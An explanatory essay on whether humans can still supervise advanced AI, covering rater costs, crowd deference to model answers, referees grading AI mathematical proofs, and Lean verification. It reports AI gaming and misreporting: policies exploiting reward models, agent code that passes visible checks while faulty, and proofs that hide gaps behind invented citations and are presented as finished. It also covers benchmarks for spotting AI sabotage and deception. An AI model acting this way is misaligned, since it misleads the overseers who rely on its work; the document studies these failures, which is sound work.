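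Spending can grow because companies hire more people, so the figures don't show that each expert is getting more expensive, either. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% next year, so it doesn't seem to expect contractors to take a larger share of revenue. It has also agreed to buy Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments where models can learn by completing tasks, with less need for human grading.

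A large developer may therefore run out of qualified people in a particular field before it runs out of money. Mercor's own test of accountants, described in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), gives some idea of how that could happen. Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do four simplified month-end closes. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. All 12 were licensed, and they averaged about five and a half years of experience, more than the four years OpenAI required of GDPval's task writers.

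The accountants scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Mercor had meant to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

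If 37% is a fair measure of what these accountants know, few of them could grade a current model's work, and a developer would need more senior people. But there are reasons to doubt that measure. The people who wrote Mercor's tasks originally designed them to make models fail, with hidden requirements that compound, so a single missed number could ruin a score. They expected juniors to score only 30% and mid-level accountants 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask. Mercor sells expert labour, so it profits if developers believe that ordinary professionals are no longer good enough. But Barton warns against reading the result as proof that accountants are replaceable, and writes that the company considered not publishing it.

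The test also measured whether these 12 people could do the work, whereas RLHF needs people who can judge it. Someone who can't produce a correct table may still recognise one, especially when comparing two versions that differ only in the figure one of them gets wrong. But if both versions contain the same mistake, the comparison doesn't draw attention to it, and an accountant who overlooks a requirement while doing the work will probably overlook it while checking too. Barton's results make a smaller pool of judges plausible, but they aren't direct evidence of one.

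### Whether fewer labels could be enough

A developer could also try to learn more from each hour of an expert's time, for example by choosing comparisons carefully. If a reward model gives a 95% probability that an expert will prefer one of two reports, and that probability is accurate, the expert's answer provides only about 0.29 bits of information. If the probability is 50%, the answer provides one bit, more than three times as much. So it seems wasteful to pay $100 for an opinion that the reward model can predict with high confidence.

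Pairs that the reward model is uncertain about are often hard for people too. If the expert is also guessing, the full bit of information is about the guess and not about the reports, and the developer spends the budget on the least reliable labels. Choosing uncertain pairs works best when the expert knows something about them that the reward model has not yet learned, but a developer can't easily identify those pairs in advance.

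Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried two selection rules. One picked outputs that a small AI grader scored inconsistently, and the other picked outputs on which the small grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither did better than picking at random. The test was narrow, because the researchers chose only a handful of examples for the grader's instructions from a pool of about 100. Careful selection could still help when a developer chooses thousands of comparisons to train on.

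Ye and Benton had much more success learning from the expert's written comments. Their "experts" were AI models, not people. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories written by Qwen3-8B, a small model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans for AI alignment experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B.

The procedure alternates between quick grading by a model and slow grading by an expert. A copy of the small model acts as the reward model, and the policy trains on its scores. After a while, the expert grades a fresh batch of the policy's outputs and explains the grades. The researchers use these explanations to update the reward model. They either add the lessons to its instructions, as examples or as a rubric (a written list of grading criteria), or fine-tune it on the expert's comments. Training then continues with the updated reward model.

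For comparison, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. This raised the expert's ratings by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the research plans. The table gives the share of that improvement that each of the other methods achieved.

| Method | Stories by Qwen3-8B | Plans by Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model grades without the expert's comments | 8% | 39% |
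| Rubric based on the comments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the comments | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics gave Haiku 4.5, the stronger model, no advantage over grading itself without any comments, probably because it was already a decent grader. Fine-tuning worked even better for it than for Qwen3-8B. If better models need less explicit grading advice, these rubrics may become less useful over time, but two models on two different tasks can't establish a trend.

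The expert's comments seem to matter. Ye and Benton trained a reward model for the stories on the expert's scores alone, using as many gradings as the version of fine-tuning that needed the most. The policy learned to exploit it within 200 training steps, and the same thing happened after every update. A reward model trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. This is encouraging for professional work, where graders spend most of the hour reading. GDPval's graders already wrote detailed reasons for their rankings, so a developer could collect comments at little extra cost.

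The savings are still smaller than the losses in the budget table. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, 33,000 expert comparisons would be as useful as 330,000 without it, but the same money buys ten times that many three-minute labels. Experts also have to spend some of their time checking the reward model. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 gradings to measure reliably how well the reward model's scores tracked the expert's. At an hour and $100 each, that many gradings would cost $100,000.

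It isn't clear how much of the gain would remain with human experts, who get tired, write shorter comments and disagree with one another. Learning from fewer judgements also gives each expert more influence, so a mistake that an expert explains persuasively could do more damage than one wrong choice among thousands. In both experiments, the expert was a much stronger model than the one it graded. Ye and Benton studied the case where experts can judge the work but don't have time to judge enough of it, so their results can't show whether comments help when the policy knows more than the expert.

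## Crowd raters beside a stronger model

Ye and Benton's experts knew more than the policies they graded. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues prepared for the opposite case, a model that knows more than its judge. They collected 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field. Other specialists in the same field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled non-experts, trained in other subjects, scored 34%, where guessing gives 25%, even though they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average.

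This gap makes GPQA useful for studying supervision, because specialists can establish the answers but even clever non-experts can't easily check them. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%. By November 2025, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists tended to get right and non-experts wrong. On questions like these, the model's answer is now far more likely to be right than one a non-expert reaches through their own research.

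### The same questions for people and models

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on a wider range of work. They gave 1,886 questions from nine sources to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. At least three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. GPT-5-mini got 98.3% right on one set of simple factual questions, so the researchers left that set out of the main analysis. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to tune their methods and the other 952 for the test.

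| Source of the questions | What they test | Crowd majority | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Facts that take a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY | Understanding a long text | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic knowledge | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting deception | 83.3% | 81.7% |
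| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting deception | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All 952 test questions | | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The crowd scored higher only on Hidden Agenda, by one question out of 60. On GPQA Diamond, even single raters scored 38.3%, more than GPQA's own non-experts, which is odd because the subset was chosen for questions that non-experts get wrong. This could be because raters secretly used a chatbot or because the selected questions were easier. Xu and colleagues warn that using domain experts might considerably change the results on the two academic sets.

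A natural way to combine two imperfect judges is to keep the model's answer where the model is probably right and use the crowd's answer elsewhere. The best version scored 69.3%, which is four more correct answers out of 952 than the model got alone. The researchers put their chance of detecting an effect that small at 5.4%. There was little to gain, because the crowd was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between them would have reached only about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to when to use the crowd's answer, since the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the three deception sets, its confidence did not predict its accuracy at all.

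Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, repeated the comparison on 3,957 items with newer models and 416 raters. In the largest sets, the task was to judge which proposed answers to a question about a culture were true, which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Three raters judged each item, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

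The crowd was still far behind the model. The researchers wanted tasks on which both sides make mistakes, so they accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a dataset because models had nearly mastered it. On one test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for example, the score was 95.8%. A developer who sampled its policy's outputs without this filter would probably find a much wider gap.

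Sonnet's and the crowd's errors only partly overlapped. Both were right on about 50% of items and both wrong on 22%. Only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, and only the crowd on 12.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would score 78.0%, well above either alone.

### Help that makes raters agree with the model

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI assistant that might help raters close the gap. In the first, called Top-N, Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the list and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would have less reason to defer to its top answer. In the second, called iterative subtask delegation, Gemini 3 Flash split the item into smaller questions. It answered the ones it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others blank.

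The crowd's overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with delegation. But where the model's own answer was wrong, the crowd's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Top-N (Sonnet) and from 36.2% to 21.8% with delegation (Gemini). Where the model was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively.

The delegation figures show how an average can improve while the judgements get less useful. The table scales these figures to 1,000 items, with some rounding.

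| | Items | Crowd right without help | Crowd right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini right | 635 | 493 | 565 |
| Gemini wrong | 365 | 132 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

The crowd gets 20 more items right but corrects 52 fewer of Gemini's mistakes. If the crowd's answers serve as training labels, those corrections are the most valuable ones, because a label that agrees with a right answer mostly confirms what the model already does, and only a correction can teach it something else. When raters repeat the model's mistake instead, the error is systematic, and in these results it persists even when three raters vote on each item.

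The average also flatters assistance more as the model improves. Let a be the model's accuracy, G the points that raters gain on items it gets right, and L the points they lose on items it gets wrong. Then

change in overall accuracy = a × G − (1 − a) × L

For delegation, a is 0.635, G is 11.5 and L is 14.4, which gives a rise of 2 points. If the model were right 90% of the time and raters responded to its help in the same way, the rise would be almost 9 points. Top-N would also have counted as an improvement if Sonnet had been right on 70% of items instead of 65%. At the extreme, a rater who copies a 90% accurate model scores 90% and corrects none of its errors. A developer who tracks only the accuracy of its assisted raters could therefore see it rise with every new model while the raters contribute less and less.

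Shuffling the answers and hiding the confidence didn't prevent deference. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of whether an AI's message was deceptive, and 16% of the time on the chatbot replies. Delegation left raters little to do. On the culture questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them.

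In one deception item, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic. The assistant picked "statistically less likely", which presumes that the user is a man. When the user asked for a definite answer on their gender, the assistant said it had no information. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive, after 22 to 50 seconds each. The Top-N list included the correct reading, but two of the three assisted raters accepted the other reading, that the assistant had told the truth.

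Some of the damage came from a weak assistant. Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual search questions, where the assistant had no web search but the Sonnet used for comparison did. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set about when it is right to treat groups differently.

The design also can't prove that the help caused the change. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record that they assigned raters to them at random. They tested Top-N only with Sonnet and delegation only with Gemini, so a difference between the methods may be a difference between the models. Small shifts in the averages deserve particular caution. The software that read the answers at first wrongly discarded 25.8% of the unassisted raters' answers on the culture questions and almost none of the delegation group's. That error accounted for most of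 delegation's apparent advantage on those questions until the team fixed it. The drops on model-wrong items are much larger than the shifts in the averages, and they appeared with both methods.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They showed raters GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers on questions where its confidence was low. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. The help did no visible harm, but single raters had started at only 28.4% on these questions, so they had few correct answers that it could have changed.

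### Time to check the answer

Crowd raters may defer to a model because they work quickly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested people with far more time. They hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers learned that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They saw its answer, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check that particular answer.

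GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers scored 74% without the list and 73% with it, so after some 16 hours of research each they did no better than if they had copied every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find anything against the answer as evidence for it. The research did have some value, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Better lists might have helped. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the wrong answers thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson in a helpful direction.

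Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. On the factual questions, accuracy was lower in longer conversations. People probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest, which requires no ability to judge the chatbot's answers. This strategy works better than either alone only while people know some things the chatbot doesn't, so the advantage disappears as the chatbot's knowledge grows to include theirs.

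People with relevant skills can make the same mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 Python programmers supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only seven people were in the advanced group. The programmers spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the fault (10.8 minutes against 5.8). These results suggest that more expert annotators would give better labels, but that each label would take longer.

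In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI wears down the attention and skill needed to check it. They add that careless approvals could feed back into training. The raters in these experiments at least faced ordinary mistakes rather than answers from a model trained to win their approval.

### What people still catch

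The case for keeping people in the process is that they are less likely than a second model to repeat the first model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly two judges' errors go together, where 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. The figure was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini but 0.41 for the crowd and a model. The crowd was less accurate overall than Gemini, yet it corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

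When told exactly what the household robot would do and with which objects, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at noticing manipulation and everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage inside routine work.

Even if people catch different errors than the model does, a developer still needs a rule for when to ask them. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pair of judges. For each one, they reported whichever rule for choosing between crowd and model did best on the test items, which should inflate the results. On average, switching between judges was still 0.3 points worse than using the better judge throughout.

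The plan has worked in at least one setting. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of Prolific raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right on 60.5% and the raters on 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts on those 280 and the AI's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

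The researchers then compared nine ways of helping raters with these low-confidence sentences. When raters saw the fact-checker's reasoning along with its verdict, they did much better where the verdict was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. Only showing the search results and quoted evidence, without the reasoning or the verdict, avoided this trade-off. With this evidence, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and went from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong, though the second difference is small enough to be chance. When several raters with this evidence voted on each of the 280 sentences, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%, which removed more than a quarter of the errors that the fact-checker made alone.

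This success depended on a confidence score that tracked accuracy well, which the later studies didn't have on their more varied tasks. Even so, the percentages imply that the fact-checker got about 236 sentences wrong and was confident about more than half of those, so they weren't sent to people and its verdict stood. People could also do the task, since the gold labels came from more careful human raters. Rishub Jain was a lead researcher on all three studies, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another.

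Hiding the verdict also only partly solves the problem for RLHF. Jain and colleagues could withhold the fact-checker's opinion, but raters still had to read the sentence they were checking. An annotator likewise has to read the outputs being compared, so if an output is itself a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, as GPT-4's sometimes were in the study of freelancers, the developer can't hide that argument from the annotator. Evidence from an independent source could still help if the annotator understands it.

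The benefit also didn't last. By a later round, the same pool of raters had become better at fact-checking, and single raters without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than having no help.

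## Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs

Most of those raters were judging subjects they hadn't studied. In First Proof, a series of tests that academic mathematicians ran in 2026, specialists judged AI proofs in their own fields. The organisers didn't use the verdicts to train a model, but the tests show how well human judgement works when the judges are about as good as a developer could hope to hire. Proofs also suit the purpose because when two referees disagree about whether a proof is correct, one of them is wrong.

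### The first batch

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), published in February, poses ten questions that eleven mathematicians drew from their own research. They had proved an answer to each in roughly five pages or less but kept the proofs off the internet. They gave the public about a week to try the questions with any AI system and set no formal grading scheme.

OpenAI tried all ten First Proof problems with an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first believed its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded it was wrong after reading First Proof's commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still thought at least five of the other attempts had a high chance of being correct.

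Google DeepMind's system seemed to solve six problems, although experts disagreed about one, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Some proofs cited a real theorem but overstated what it proves, and others had a crucial mistake buried in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that nobody who understood the vocabulary would make some of these mistakes. Such mistakes are probably harder to catch, because referees can usually assume that a person who writes fluently about a field knows its basics.

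### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal test, which ran from March to June. The ten new problems ranged from computability theory to von Neumann algebras. Each had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages, which one outside expert had checked. Several public models had tried the problems beforehand and solved none.

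The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, software that calls public models many times and checks their output: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil produced nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

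Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to referee the AI proofs. The problems' authors had suggested candidates for referees. Each solution carried an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that referees wouldn't know which system had written it. Two or three referees judged each solution, depending on how intricate it looked, and gave the most weight to correctness. The editors then combined the reports on each solution into one of four grades.

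| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or a correct proof with poor citations or writing | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | No clearly salvageable strategy | 19 |

First Proof counted the top two grades as passes. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, ChatGPT and Moonshot to five each, and Momus, which had a software fault, to one.

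To separate minor from major revisions, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a specialist to fix the error without anyone checking the fix. They also ruled that a correct, comprehensible proof could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its citations. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about Möbius bands passed under this rule, even though it followed a published paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, almost line by line in places and never cited it. A journal would probably have rejected the solution immediately. With different instructions, the same experts would have produced different labels.

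### Where the referees differed

The editors' summaries describe no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed. On the computability problem, one referee called ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions. The referees debated whether ProofCouncil's proof on matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence) deserved major revisions or rejection. One referee placed ChatGPT's proof about von Neumann algebras between major revisions and rejection. However, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* called the pass mark somewhat murky and for that reason put the best system's score at six or seven.

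This agreement isn't directly comparable with GDPval's 71%, though it looks much better. First Proof's referees graded each proof on its own instead of comparing it with another. They also worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions, although the organisers told them to make their own judgements. Agreement also can't show whether all the referees missed the same error. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) makes this point about journal refereeing, citing earlier research.

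The referees had another advantage over an annotator judging proofs of open problems, because human proofs existed for all ten problems. Their reports often compare the AI's argument with the human one. Two of the Momus solutions tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, and a referee who knows the right answer can easily reject such a proof.

### Careful steps around a missing one

Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems proved the routine parts in great detail and skipped the hardest step. ChatGPT's proof on matroids was mostly clear. It covered easy material at length, but the crucial step got only a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works irrelevant to the claim. A reader who judged the proof by how much of it was correct would have given it a high score.

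False citations could hide the same kind of gap. For a problem by Larry Guth about maps between four-dimensional rectangles, ChatGPT cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove. The rest of the proof followed trivially from that theorem, which does not appear in the paper. All three referees noticed, but someone who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the logic.

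ChatGPT's attempt at a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation contained a subtler error. The argument needed a property to hold everywhere, but ChatGPT cited a result that guarantees it only "almost everywhere", which allows some exceptions. ChatGPT had itself identified this property as the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate". All three referees recommended rejection.

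ProofCouncil solved the same problem by a different route from the human authors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. An unfamiliar method therefore doesn't always prevent a specialist from checking a proof, although this one relied on a lemma already in the literature.

Correct proofs could also be hard to check. All three referees of Moonshot's solution to a problem about lattices agreed that it was right, but one called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". RLHF annotators who struggle to follow a correct proof may prefer an easier one with a gap in it, and the reward model would then learn that preference.

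### Penalties for wrong proofs

The third batch, in October, tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. About thirty referees again graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that this time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a badly cited proof no longer had to get the same grade as one with a small error.

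A wrong proof could now score below zero, while a blank page or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, points out that this scoring makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scale ran from −1 to 1 and that a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Anthropic's system, Siege, submitted nothing on five problems.

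First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and that every problem was solved by at least one system. Every solution from Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model, contained major errors. Writing and citation were still weaker than correctness. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's had negative average scores for exposition. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling these results with June's because the problems and scoring had changed.

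An RLHF comparison has no equivalent of a score of zero. All four systems failed on Guth's problem in June. ProofCouncil's proof made some progress and was clearly marked as incomplete, while ChatGPT's cited an invented theorem and was presented as finished. An annotator comparing the two would have had to choose one, and the reward model would have learned only that one was better than the other. If the annotator had missed the false citation, ChatGPT's proof would probably have won because it looked finished.

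### Is checking easier than proving?

Jan Leike, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, and others argue that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, people can keep supervising models on tasks that people couldn't do themselves. RLHF has always relied on some version of this assumption.

The second batch gives the argument some support, because for most of the problems a specialist could judge a proof much faster than the problem's human author had found one. Thirty people working for two days is 60 days of specialist time, or about a day and a half per solution. Since each solution had two or three referees, one report took between half and three quarters of a day. That is far longer than a GDPval comparison, but the human authors had needed from a few hours to four or five months to solve the problems.

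The models wrote solutions even faster than the mathematicians checked them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 39 minutes on average to write one, for roughly $12. Leike compares a person who judges with a person who produces, but a developer also has to compare the person who judges with the model that produces.

Some checks were quick. Momus's attempt at Guth's problem stated two inequalities on its first page, and a referee showed that both were false by scaling the rectangles by a factor of c. This multiplies the left-hand side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right-hand side by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. For another problem, the referees built an explicit counterexample to a lemma in Moonshot's proof. Neither check depended on the rest of the proof.

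Rejecting a proof may take only one such check, but to accept it, the referee must be confident in every step. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) explains why this gets harder as proofs get longer. If a proof isn't clearly divided into parts, the reader has to keep the whole argument in mind and track long chains of dependencies. If each part states exactly what it assumes and concludes, the reader can check the parts one at a time. First Proof's page limits kept its problems among the easier ones to check.

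When a proof leaves out a step, checking it can require referees to prove that step themselves. ProofCouncil's proof on matroids relied on a supposed fact that isn't in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time on it, decided that it was probably true, and agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They could see that the proof was incomplete, but couldn't be sure it was repairable without doing that work themselves. In a probability problem, ChatGPT relied on a lemma so strong that even a slightly weaker version is a form of an open conjecture, so a referee might have had to settle the conjecture to decide whether the lemma was true.

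First Proof could treat such gaps as failures because a proof is supposed to contain its own justification. Most work that annotators judge isn't expected to meet that standard. A business plan or a proposal for an experiment always leaves some claims unproved, so annotators have to estimate whether those claims are true, which can require as much knowledge as writing the document did.

Referees' occasional mistakes do more harm when more of the proofs are wrong. Suppose referees accept every correct proof and have a false positive rate of 10%, meaning that they also accept 10% of the wrong ones (an invented figure). If 44% of the proofs are correct, which was the pass rate in June, then 89% of the accepted proofs are correct. If only 10% are correct, that figure falls to 53%, even though the referees are just as careful. Developers who push a model towards problems at the edge of its ability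 should expect more of its proofs to be wrong, and therefore more of their positive labels to be wrong too.

### More proofs than referees

In October, OpenAI released 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems that an unreleased model had attempted. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts 722 manuscripts. Refereeing them at a day and a half each would take one person about 1,100 days, or more than four working years, and no one person could judge them all. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days of the release. They consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

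Software can find some of the errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced OSVerify, a system built at Stanford. One part searches a proof for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another part decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The idea resembles Leike's but applies within checking itself, since finding an error means searching the whole proof and confirming a suspected one doesn't.

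They tested this idea on First Proof solutions with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 at distinguishing valid proofs from invalid ones, and 0.90 at distinguishing serious errors from false alarms and minor errors. The same approach might help people, provided that most of the suspected errors they're given are worth pursuing. Most of the suggestions weren't worth pursuing when freelancers checked GPT-4's answers with lists that GPT-4 itself had written.

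OSVerify found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu reports that experts confirmed the mistakes, but that the main conclusions survived revision. Nie and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes. This compares OSVerify with other AI models, so it isn't evidence that OSVerify outperforms careful human referees.

A better example of an error that people had missed comes from a paper in which Liu, a Stanford mathematician, and two co-authors prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Neither they nor twelve rounds of checks with other AI models had caught an error in an early draft. OSVerify found it and suggested how to fix the three places it affected. Liu also helped write the OSVerify paper, so this was not an independent test.

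### What a proof checker removes

Lean is a language in which people or AI models can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. That program, a small one called the kernel, tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof that appeals to standard arguments fails unless someone supplies them, and a proof that cites an invented theorem fails because the theorem isn't in the library. An author could add the missing theorem as an assumption, but Lean can list every assumption behind a result, so readers can check for this.

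When a proof assistant's kernel has checked a proof, nobody has to trust a referee's judgement of it or the author's reputation. Anyone can run the same check on another computer and get the same answer. Readers still have to trust the kernel, but running several independently written checkers reduces the risk that a bug in one of them lets a bad proof through.

Proof-checking software has already verified a proof that human referees couldn't fully check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack balls, which filled some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't check all the computations. Hales started a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, and it succeeded in 2014.

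Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, also describes submitting a flawed sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer guessed from the history of such attempts that the proof contained an error and, without looking for it, suggested using Lean. Formalising the last step forced Fukui to write down a claim that the manuscript had never proved. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but it needed to show that their values are never squares. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

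Barkallah and colleagues warn that formalising research can take months or years of expert effort, because the libraries lack much of modern mathematics. AI is quickly reducing that effort. In September, Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely on its own.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. The hypothesis says that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it. The accompanying four-page note doesn't contain the argument, and in it Alpöge mentions not yet having mastered the mathematics surrounding the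 proof.

The checking took about a day and involved no journal referee. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines. Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, compiled every file, listed the axioms behind the main theorems and ran an independently written kernel. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

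The kernel established that the proof proves a particular formal statement. People had to judge whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and they had done most of this work years earlier, when they wrote and reviewed Mathlib's definition. An early version included s = 1, where zeta has no finite value but Lean assigns it one that nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had happened to be zero, s = 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Other mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1. In November, people used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

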